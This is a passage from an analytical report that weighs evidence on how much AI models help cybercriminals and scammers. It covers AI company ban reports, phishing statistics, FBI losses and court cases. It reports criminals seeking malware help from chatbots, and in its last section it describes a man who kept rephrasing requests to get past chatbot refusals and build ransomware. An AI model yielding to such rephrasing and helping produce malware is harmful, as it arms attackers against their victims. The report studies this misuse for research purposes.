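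Their argument is stronger for malware than for fraud. A model that reliably produced undetectable malware would be valuable, hard to set up and easy to sell access to, so the lack of a market is decent evidence that nobody had one to offer. But criminals don't need to buy a guide to translate a message with ChatGPT. When forum users asked for automated tools to browse online shops, others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents. A lack of discussion can therefore mean either that AI is useless for a task or that it is so easy to use that people don't need to discuss it.

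Hughes and colleagues think the second explanation may apply to talk of using AI to write web articles. Such talk peaked early and then steadily declined, perhaps because the methods had started to work. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found only three mentions of AI on the board about banks and five on the one about money laundering. They can't tell whether AI has little to offer in those areas, has yet to spread there, or is being used by people who prefer not to discuss it on a semi-public forum.

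A market can also develop outside these forums, as the one for EvilTokens did on Telegram. Large fraud operations may not need a market. Workers in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied can learn from coworkers and managers, so they could rely on ChatGPT for years without asking a forum for help.

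## What AI companies report about accounts they have banned

Criminals who use a company's chatbot leave a record of what they asked, even if they stay silent on forums. AI companies search these records for abuse, ban the accounts they catch and publish some of what they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an unusually detailed analysis of 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's models were among the best available at the time, but downloadable models have probably matched them since.

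### What the users asked for

Automated detection and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts, all of which had broken the company's rules on hacking. Anthropic banned other accounts that year, but the analysis includes only those with enough detail to show what the user was trying to do. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the methods and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue.

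| What the user sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine in a victim's network | 6.5% |

People asked for help with preparing attacks far more often than with directing them from inside a network. Of the 832 accounts, only 54 sought help with moving between a victim's machines. The low number isn't evidence that Claude was bad at this task, because attackers have to break into a network before they can move through it, and the analysis doesn't show how many got that far.

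Anthropic's selection of accounts also favours malware over fraud. It included accounts that had broken its rules on hacking and left enough detail to classify. Someone translating replies to a romance-scam victim might do neither, and a catalogue of ways to break into computers has no obvious entry for that work. So the 69% doesn't show that criminals in general want malware more than help with writing.

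Each entry in the data also records what someone tried to do with the model, whether or not it worked. A person who asked for a password stealer and got a broken one would still count towards the 69%.

Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, and tool development fell by 12%. Looking up accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and automatically copying data out rose by 6.2%. The changes are small, and Guru and colleagues say the most common techniques stayed much the same. Criminals may have wanted less help with phishing, or they may have taken that work to other models. Anthropic may also have become better at catching people who were already inside a network.

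### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- *Threat* (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled they seemed, how they tried to avoid detection, and any intelligence linking them to known attackers.
- *Vulnerability* (up to 35) covers how far the model could enable the harm requested. Tools that can act by themselves, such as Claude Code, earn more points than a chat window.
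- *Impact* (up to 30) covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to notice someone who has built working malware before there is a victim. A hypothetical account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 60. That is well above the average of 46.8, and above the 56.4 averaged by the 54 accounts that sought help with moving through a network.

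The score therefore measures how worried defenders should be about an account. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't count successful attacks.

Among the accounts Anthropic banned, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations. They also say that more people are using AI for attacks, which can't be inferred from a share alone. Suppose Anthropic banned 100 accounts rated medium risk or higher in each half, along with 200 low-risk accounts in the first half and 80 in the second. The share rated medium risk or higher would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of those accounts stayed the same.

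A fairly small change in scores could also produce the rise. If scores followed a bell curve, with about two-thirds of accounts within 10 points of the average, raising every score by about 6 points would be enough. Some of that increase could come from the scoring itself. The same request might score higher when made to a newer model that can enable more harm, and Anthropic's safety classifiers, which help to set the impact score, may have changed during the year. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people with low or middling skill asking for help during live attacks.

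An earlier version of the data covered 793 accounts over 11 months. Fewer than 1% were rated high or critical, so almost all of those at "medium risk or higher" were medium.

### Whether skill predicts uplift

Guru and colleagues conclude that a user's technical skill only weakly predicts how much uplift they get from AI. They base this on a correlation of 0.28 between the skill rating and the rest of the risk score, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

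But the rest of the score doesn't measure uplift. Suppose an expert and a beginner each get Claude to write the same working password stealer. The expert saves an afternoon, while the beginner gets something they couldn't have made alone. The beginner's uplift is much larger, but both could get the same points because the model enabled the same harm. The score also counts intent and attempts to avoid detection, which have little to do with how much the model helped. A weak correlation with this score is compatible with beginners gaining most, as in several experiments, or with experienced programmers gaining most, as forum users report.

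The measurement is rough too. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and when an agent does most of the work, its competence may be hard to tell apart from the user's. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. For example, if 30% of the variation in each measure were random error, a measured correlation of 0.28 would mean a true correlation of 0.4.

The choice of accounts could also make skill seem to matter less among banned accounts than it does among criminals as a whole. If a company notices people either because they seem expert or because their requests are alarming, the unskilled people it catches will tend to be the alarming ones. The same effect might explain why people who used only the chat window scored about as high as those who used Claude Code, even though the formula gives Claude Code more points.

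Guru and colleagues also show that leaving skill out of the score hardly changes the ranking of the accounts, which means that a few skilled users aren't distorting the results. This isn't evidence about who benefits most, because removing a small part of a total usually leaves the ranking much the same.

The number of techniques a person asked about correlated equally weakly with their score, at 0.27. The highest-scoring account, which belonged to a state espionage operation, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The typical account used 16. Guru and colleagues suggest that such a range might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. But asking a chatbot about 16 techniques takes much less effort than mastering them, so the figure is weak evidence that these users had become as capable as such an operation.

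### Verizon's comparison with known malware

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents by the American telecoms company Verizon, used the 793-account version of the data. It found a median of 15 techniques per account, with 40 or 50 in extreme cases. Verizon thanks two of the three Anthropic researchers as research partners. Because the report analyzes the same accounts, its findings don't independently confirm Anthropic's.

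Verizon also tested whether criminals were using AI for anything unusual. Using MITRE's published list of known malware and hacking tools, it counted how many of these programs already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in at most one known program.

Verizon judges from this that the main effect of AI so far is operational, "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". The data are strong evidence that the techniques are known, but weaker evidence about scale, because a list of techniques doesn't show how many attacks anyone carried out or how quickly.

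Verizon points out that the test could miss a completely new technique, because Anthropic sorted everything into an existing catalogue. Guru and colleagues similarly complain that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that carries out a whole attack and decides each next step itself. An attack made up entirely of familiar techniques could still be new in its speed or in how few people it needed.

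Verizon also compared what people asked Claude about with how attackers got into organisations. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the techniques for gaining entry, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. In Verizon's own records of breaches, phishing accounted for 16% of first entries, the same as the year before, while exploiting flaws rose from 20% to 31%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. It thinks less experienced groups may now write better text in English or their victims' language, without this getting more of them in.

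That is a reasonable reading, but the comparison is loose. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, so they overlap with Anthropic's data for only eight months. Phishing could also have become more common without its share changing, if other methods grew equally fast. And Verizon's study covers organisations, so it leaves out fraud against individuals, where translation and long conversations should matter most.

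Verizon's 31% covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not anyone used AI to find it. CGTN (2026) went further than the evidence when it reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials as a cause of breaches. Verizon warned that its judgement of AI's effect might be out of date by publication.

### What Google and OpenAI say about criminals

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scam scripts, impersonate people, translate messages and keep victims talking. OpenAI also banned Russian-language groups that were trying to refine password stealers and programs for controlling other people's computers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), attackers were adding AI to their existing tools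 and rarely designed their work around it.

IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI had so far seen no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive abilities. OpenAI's February 2026 fraud cases, which included romance scams and fake legal services, also followed long-standing tactics, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that partly automated its scam by combining a chatbot with replies that people drafted in ChatGPT.

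OpenAI's finding that its models gave these users no new abilities doesn't mean the models gave them no uplift, because the profits of a fraud depend more on cost and volume than on novelty.

Google's view changed more over the same period. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware that called an AI model while it ran. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, said that government-backed hackers and propagandists had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". Among criminals, it described a growing interest in agents that could automate spear phishing or develop malware, without evidence that anyone was using them in real attacks. It also mentioned a phishing kit built with AI-generated code.

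By May 2026 Google had found a more significant case, in which well-known criminal groups were planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that the groups had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the code to exploit it. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of such use on the forums up to the end of 2025.

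Google based its judgement on the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that language models are better at spotting than older scanning tools. The exploit only got past a second login check, so the criminals would still have needed a valid password for each victim. Google doubts that the criminals used its own Gemini models, and the code isn't enough to determine whether the work required a frontier model.

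The same report describes a use of AI that clearly didn't require a frontier model. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to interpret what is on the screen and choose where to tap. Google disabled the online resources behind the malware and found no apps containing it in its official store.

These are the exceptions in Google's account. Google says attackers of all kinds most often use language models as ordinary people do, to look things up and solve problems with their work. This includes debugging, though most of the groups that Google names as using Gemini for debugging or translation are working for governments. OpenAI's reports are better evidence of fraudsters doing the same.

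Google's warnings became stronger in the autumn. According to Gizmodo, Google reported in September that attackers had moved beyond simple prompts over the previous quarter. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) says that criminals as well as state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google described a move towards systems in which several AI agents work together, under a title saying that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

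This changes how much of the work the model does, and it needn't be confined to the best models. The penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' study did much better with an agent running on a cheap model. But Google's reports don't show how common agents are among ordinary criminals. The headline of Woollacott (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI". That may well be true, but "using AI" covers both a fraudster who occasionally translates an email and a gang that runs agents all day.

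### What the companies can't see

All of these findings depend on which users a company catches, and it catches some kinds far more easily than others. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot to translate scam messages and 100 use it to write malware. If the company detects 1% of the translators and half of the malware writers, it will ban 10 translators and 50 malware writers. Its bans will then include five times as many malware writers as translators, even though ten times as many people used the chatbot for translation. Requests that look like office work are the hardest to detect, and they make up much of what below-frontier models can do for criminals.

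Counts of banned accounts can also overstate or understate the number of people involved. Google reports that some attackers register accounts automatically and move from one to the next to exploit free trials. A user whom Anthropic banned three times could appear in its data as three "actors", while several gang members might share one account.

Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. A fraudster could translate messages with ChatGPT, then use a downloaded model for whatever ChatGPT refused. OpenAI would see the translations, but no company would see what the fraudster did with the downloaded model. Company reports are therefore almost useless for judging how much reduced-refusal models help criminals, since people can run those models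 on their own computers.

An AI company usually can't see what a user does after the conversation ends. It may know that someone asked for a fake invoice, but not whether a victim paid it. Google can learn more than most companies because its Mandiant business investigates break-ins. Google has linked some use of Gemini to later attacks, and the clearest links it has described involve government-backed groups.

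The companies also have an interest in how they present these cases. Reports of bans show that a company is watching for abuse, and a finding of nothing new reassures readers about its products. Alarming findings can be useful too. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) declares that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and then promotes a Google defence service that runs on Gemini. Anthropic's analysis includes an account of its new safeguards. Because companies can benefit from both reassuring and alarming findings, their interests don't suggest a simple correction. Outsiders can't reread the conversations to check how a company classified them, so readers must rely on its judgement.

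### Why these records can't supply a baseline

A company's records cover only people who used its model. They show some of what those people used it for, but not what they would have done without it.

Analysing more accounts wouldn't solve this. With 83,200 accounts, Anthropic would know much more precisely what its detected users asked for, but it would still have no comparison group. Comparing users whom the model refused with those it helped wouldn't work either, because the refused users probably made more blatant requests and so would differ in skill or caution. The company also wouldn't know how either group's crimes turned out. A fair comparison would require choosing at random which suspected criminals to help, and no company could defend doing that.

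Verizon's count of known malware comes closest to describing what people could have used instead of Claude. It shows that when someone asked Claude about a technique, dozens of existing programs usually already used it. But it doesn't show whether that person could have found one of those programs, afforded it and made it work. An experienced criminal might already have had several of them, while a beginner with no contacts on the forums might have had no usable alternative.

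## Measurements of attacks and losses

Companies that run email filters can count attacks that no AI company would see, because a filter handles a criminal's messages whether they came from ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a person. But these companies have to infer from the message itself whether a model wrote it. Published figures for the share of phishing that involves AI range from under 5% to over 80%, and they are based on different sets of emails and different signs of AI use.

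### Estimating the share that AI writes

The most careful estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the email security company Barracuda. They ran hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails, sent between February 2022 and April 2025, through software that detects AI-written text. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they couldn't be certain whether a person or an AI had written any recent email, but could assume that people had written nearly all those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any of these older emails flagged as AI-written was almost certainly a mistake, so the researchers could use them to estimate the false-positive rate. They also tested the detectors on AI emails they had generated themselves.

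An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the raw count. If *f* is the share of emails the detector flags, *e* is the share of human emails it flags by mistake, and *t* is the share of AI emails it catches, then the true AI share is

(*f* − *e*) / (*t* − *e*)

Suppose a detector flags 14% of business email compromise messages as AI-written, catches 90% of AI emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The true AI-written share is then (0.14 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 15%. If the detector wrongly flags 6% of human emails instead, the true share is about 10%. The table applies the same invented error rates to spam, of which the detector flags 51%.

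| Human emails wrongly flagged | AI emails caught | True AI share of spam | True AI share of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| 6% | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| 1% | 70% | 72% | 19% |

Assuming five more false alarms per hundred human-written emails cuts the estimated share of AI-written emails by a third for business email compromise but hardly changes it for spam. Small shares are therefore much less certain than large ones. A detector that misses many AI-written emails makes the estimate too low, which matters more where AI writes a large share of the emails.

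A detector calibrated on old emails may make more mistakes on new ones, because people's writing may have changed since 2022. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day, for example, may start to write like it. Cruder methods can mistake human writing for a model's even without such a change. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* lists "I hope this message finds you well" among the signs that a model wrote a malicious email, but office workers were opening emails that way long before ChatGPT.

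### What Barracuda's emails contained

The researchers estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025. Those figures come from the most precise of their three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Any model that criminals could have used by then is below the frontier now. Barracuda (2026) was still publicising the April 2025 spam figure in February 2026.

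Spam includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud, and some of that advertising comes from lawful businesses that may well use chatbots to write it. Business email compromise is a better guide to crime, and the share of those emails detected as AI-written was much lower, at 14%. That figure may be too low, because these frauds often start with a line or two asking whether the recipient is at their desk, which gives a detector little text to analyze.

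Filtering mistakes can also distort such a sample. Many honest people use models to polish their emails, and Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) gives the example of someone doing business in a country whose etiquette they don't know. In tests that Teesside University describes, Yahoo's filter wrongly marked 58 to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, while Outlook let them all through. Suppose a filter catches 1,000 real spam emails, 400 of them AI-written, and also catches 100 honest emails that a model had polished. A researcher who treats all 1,100 as spam will find that AI wrote 45% of the spam, when the true figure is 40%. Barracuda's filter may make fewer such mistakes than Yahoo's. The sample could also understate AI's share, because it leaves out AI-written attacks that got past the filter.

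A detector also does not distinguish a fraudster who had a model write the whole message from one who wrote it and had a model correct the grammar. Barracuda's emails suggest that senders often used AI for this kind of modest help. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda interprets as senders testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. The researchers had no record of how recipients responded, so they could not determine how much, if anything, senders gained from using AI.

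### Hoxhunt's December surge

Hoxhunt, which trains employees to spot phishing, reported a much more sudden change. AI-generated messages made up under 5% of attacks in each of the first 11 months of 2025. Their share jumped from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January (Baker and Cartier, 2026, *Phishing Trends Report*).

Hoxhunt's staff took samples of emails that its customers' employees had reported and looked for visible signs of AI. Many of these signs concerned layout or code:

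- labels such as "Main Content" left in the code behind the email
- emojis next to the requested action
- buttons with rounded corners
- boxes with a thick left border
- polished, formal language

A plain email written with ChatGPT would show few of them. This may be why Hoxhunt found so little AI in the same months that Barracuda's researchers found it in half of spam.

The December emails also used the same kind of highlighted box whichever company they impersonated, with only the colours and sometimes the logo changed. If the supplier of one popular phishing kit had used a model to redesign its templates that autumn, thousands of customers could have started sending "AI phishing" without using a chatbot themselves. Baker and Cartier don't propose this explanation, but it would fit a jump within a single month better than thousands of criminals changing their habits at once.

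The "14x surge" in their report is a rise in the AI share, from 4% to 56%, and does not directly measure the total. If other phishing had stayed level, the total must have more than doubled for AI to reach 56%. Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing, show no such jump. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* recorded 853,244 attacks in the last quarter of 2025, 4% fewer than in the previous quarter. The two organisations count different things, but the comparison suggests that AI-made templates mostly replaced older ones.

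The AI shares also come from smaller samples than some coverage implies, and November's sample was the smallest of the three. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* describes a report based on millions of reported emails, which is true only of the report as a whole. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalisation was fairly common but not very good. Some emails still contained unfilled placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" where the victim's company name should have been, and such mistakes did not become rarer during 2025. However, Sivesind (2026), in *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*, calls the AI attacks "highly personalized".

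Hoxhunt's samples contain only emails that got past a filter and that an employee then recognised as suspicious. They leave out the emails that fooled everyone, so they can't show whether AI made phishing more successful.

### Kaseya's 83%

The software company Kaseya says AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports Kaseya's evidence that 83% of phishing emails and 40% of business email compromise attacks use AI in some way. Kaseya took both figures from what it calls industry research.

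The 83% may come from another security company, KnowBe4. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, attributes an almost identical figure, 82%, to KnowBe4's 2025 report on phishing trends. Without knowing how the figure was produced, we can't tell whether "in some way" means that a model wrote the message, corrected a sentence or designed a button. Kaseya also repeats the click rates of 54% and 12%, apparently from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues.

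Another number in the same article, the annual cost of phishing, is certainly wrong. In a passage about complaints to the FBI, the article says this cost rose from $18.7 billion to $70 billion, but all the online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $21 billion. Phishing wasn't among the FBI's ten costliest categories that year, and the tenth cost $282 million, so "billion" is probably a slip for "million". The FBI's figure for phishing is low partly because a phishing email is often the start of a fraud that belongs in another category.

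### Proofpoint and "AI slop"

Selena Larson, a researcher at Proofpoint, another email security company, gave a very different account at a conference in Dublin in November 2026. She called the idea of AI making attackers better, faster and stronger "marketing nonsense". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports her examples. Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the code does. TA4903, a group that specialises in phishing and business email compromise, used to send sophisticated imitations of US government messages. Since it started using AI, its emails often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. Its AI-built phishing sites are simple and look alike, which makes them easier to spot.

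Larson also thinks that perfect regional spelling and grammar can make a phishing message less believable, because real colleagues make mistakes. Barracuda assumes that polished writing makes a message more believable, but neither Larson nor Barracuda measured how readers reacted.

In December Proofpoint repeated the argument in *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), which contrasts the warnings about AI with a reality it calls "much sloppier". But in a sales brief (2026), the company says that AI can automate 80 to 90% of an attack and lets criminals personalise an attack for each victim. Larson's remarks are more persuasive than the brief because they go against her employer's interest in selling protection from AI.

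But her examples are individual cases, and researchers notice careless cases most easily. A criminal who sends a blank email or leaves a chatbot's comments in the code reveals the use of AI, while one who checks the model's work just looks competent. If half of all criminals using AI were careful and only the careless half were recognisable, every known case would look sloppy. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of the security company's AI report, says that in many incidents the company's monitoring data can't show whether AI helped the attacker.

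Using AI may still have made commercial sense for TA4903. If the group can prepare five campaigns in the time one used to take, and each brings in half as much as before, its income rises to two and a half times its earlier level. Larson accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns. Her evidence counts mainly against the claim that AI makes individual attacks more sophisticated. Sophos (2026) largely agrees on that point, saying that AI is changing the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals.

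### Total volume

The total volume of phishing has not climbed steadily as models improved, as it should have if the effort of writing were the main thing holding phishing back. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), there were 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when there were 597,789. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and the models available were far weaker.

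The counts also depend on whether users can report an attack. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. APWG notes that some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it because they classify the messages as harmful. Changes in this blocking could therefore account for part of the swing, rather than changes in criminal activity.

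### Phishing by language

Growth in phishing in languages that fraudsters used to avoid would be a better sign of AI's effect than growth in total phishing, because models should help most with translation. Barracuda's email data is of little use for measuring this, because most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

The security company CrowdStrike has described criminals using models to write convincing phishing emails in several languages. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) recounts one of its examples, a Russia-based gang that used AI to make its emails more credible to Ukrainian speakers. Ukrainian is closely related to Russian and many people speak both, so the gang could probably have found a human writer easily.

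Criminals can also reach new countries without writing anything. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes Lighthouse, a Chinese-language service that sells hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites, which attracted more than a million potential victims in at least 121 countries. Once someone has translated a template, every customer can use it.

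A rise in phishing in Hungarian wouldn't by itself show that AI caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that phishing after 2022 tripled in Hungarian and doubled in Spanish, a language that criminals could already write or translate well. Hungarian phishing would presumably have doubled without AI, so AI could explain only the remaining factor of 1.5. Even that assumes that no new phishing kits or local money mules reached Hungary in the same period. A stronger test would compare frauds that need a lot of original writing, such as romance scams, with fake parcel notices in the same language. If AI were responsible, the romance scams should have grown more.

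### Complaints to the FBI

Losses matter more than emails, but they are even harder to connect with AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), people filed more than a million complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time and found 22,364 (about 2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (about 4%).

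The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This difference may come from the types of scam rather than the use of AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. Across all complaints, investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion in 2025, or 41% of reported losses. These scams tend to take large sums from each victim, so a higher proportion of them raises the average whether or not AI helped the scammers.

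SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI says it may be too low. Victims of a romance scam cannot know that a model wrote the messages, and they are more likely to mention AI if they later realised that a voice or video was fake. The count therefore probably misses most of the writing and translation that below-frontier models can do. It may also include scams that didn't involve AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the 22,364 as complaints that "contained references to" AI, and a victim of a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading would naturally mention AI.

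beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, from the Consumer Federation of America. The federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes, $148.2 billion, is 7.1 times the FBI's total, to allow for victims who never report the crime. Multiplying $893 million by 7.1 also gives $6.3 billion, so the larger figure seems to contain no new information about AI. It also assumes that victims of AI-related fraud are as likely to report it as other victims are.

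The overall trend in losses also can't show how much AI helps criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that losses to online fraud rose about 11%, from $16 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025. Complaints of all kinds rose from 859,532 to more than a million over the same year, so some of the extra losses may reflect more reporting. The FBI has no 2024 figure for AI-related fraud to compare with its 2025 figure.

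### Scams that buy AI tools

Chainalysis, the company where Burns Koven works, traces cryptocurrency payments, so it can see some scammers buying tools as well as taking money from victims. It compared scams whose operators had paid AI vendors in cryptocurrency with scams whose operators hadn't.

| | Linked to AI vendors | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
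| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, describing "the same operation" reaching more people and converting more of them. But the comparison is between different operations, and the ones that bought AI tools may have been bigger to begin with.

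This could easily produce the gap, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI tools are worthless, and that 100 large gangs take $5 million each while 900 small ones take $500,000 each. Large gangs have more money and staff to try things out, so 60% of them buy the tools, compared with 5% of the small gangs.

| | Bought AI tools | Didn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Large gangs ($5 million each) | 60 | 40 |
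| Small gangs ($500,000 each) | 45 | 855 |
| Average takings | $3.1 million | $0.7 million |

The buyers take more than four times as much on average, very close to what Chainalysis found, although the tools did nothing for anyone.

Other figures in the testimony suggest that something like this is happening. In the same kind of comparison, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Renting a kit is very unlikely to multiply a small scammer's income by 688. More plausibly, the gaps are this large because serious operations buy all these things and amateurs buy none of them.

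Chainalysis's figures also don't show that AI made the scams more persuasive. The AI-linked scams took in about nine times as much money a day from about nine times as many payments, so the typical payment was probably about the same size. The extra payments could come from better persuasion, but they could equally come from contacting more people or having more staff. Chainalysis didn't measure what share of the people contacted paid.

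The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI. Chainalysis sees only tools bought with cryptocurrency, and Burns Koven notes that many scammers pay for AI in other ways. A scammer who uses a free chatbot would also count as having no link to an AI vendor. If AI does help scammers, the comparison therefore understates the benefit. The vendors sell face-swapping and deepfake software as well as language models, so even a real effect might have little to do with text.

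Chainalysis could come closer to an answer by using the data it has to track each gang's takings before and after it first bought AI tools, and comparing them with those of similar-sized gangs that bought later. A gang might still buy the tools because it was already expanding, so the best evidence would come from an event outside the gangs' control, such as a vendor's sudden closure. If the takings of the vendor's customers fell while those of similar gangs held steady, the tools had probably been earning them money. But closures may be too brief to show this. When Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a large marketplace for such services, most vendors carried on elsewhere with little interruption.

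Since about 2022, according to the same testimony, income from romance-baiting scams has dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven uses this to show that the people behind the scams are in East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams still depend on those people, because automated chats would continue through the holiday. But money launderers also take holidays, and a pause in their work might have the same effect.

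### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike (2026) reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. The figure covers all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI played a part in each attack. Palmer's article describes it as a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks", which is a different claim. If a gang once used a chatbot to translate an email, all its attacks could count toward CrowdStrike's figure, including those that involved a stolen password and no AI.

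The meaning of the 89% increase depends heavily on whether CrowdStrike counted the same groups in both years. CrowdStrike tracks more than 281 groups. If each carried out ten attacks a year, and the number it knew to be using AI rose from 100 to 189, attacks by AI-using groups would rise by 89%, from 1,000 to 1,890, even though the total number of attacks stayed the same. AI spread so fast in 2025 that some growth of this kind seems almost unavoidable unless the list of groups was fixed.

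CrowdStrike also says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks. This is more informative because it describes how particular groups changed over time, but it doesn't compare them with groups that didn't adopt AI, many of which may also have become more active. CrowdStrike recorded 141% more spam in 2025 and 130% more incidents linked to North Korea. Expanding groups also have more reason to try new tools, just as Chainalysis's richer scammers have more money to buy them. If the other groups' attacks had risen by 80%, AI could account for very little of the 89% increase, but if they had stayed level, the case that AI contributed would be much stronger.

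## Individual cases from investigators and courts

Police who seize a computer, or an AI company that reads an account's conversations, can sometimes find out what AI did in a particular crime, which counts of attacks and losses don't show. They may also learn how much the offender could do without AI, which is the closest thing to a baseline available from a real crime.

### Ransomware from free chatbots

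In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old without technical training, of creating a computer virus with AI. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports a sentence of three years in prison, suspended for four. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes how he combined answers from several chatbots, using his phone and home computer. The program was meant to encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency, but he reportedly never used it. According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, he made it in under six hours and had to keep rephrasing his requests to get past refusals.

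Hayashi would still have needed to get into someone's computer and collect the ransom to earn anything. He could also have found ransomware without a chatbot, since the source code of one well-known family, Babuk, leaked in 2021, but he would have had to know where to look and what to do with it. He told police that he thought he "could do anything" if he used AI, according to The Japan Times (2024). The chatbots seem to have made him confident enough to start, much like RAND's "onboarding" uplift, without giving him everything he needed to complete an attack.

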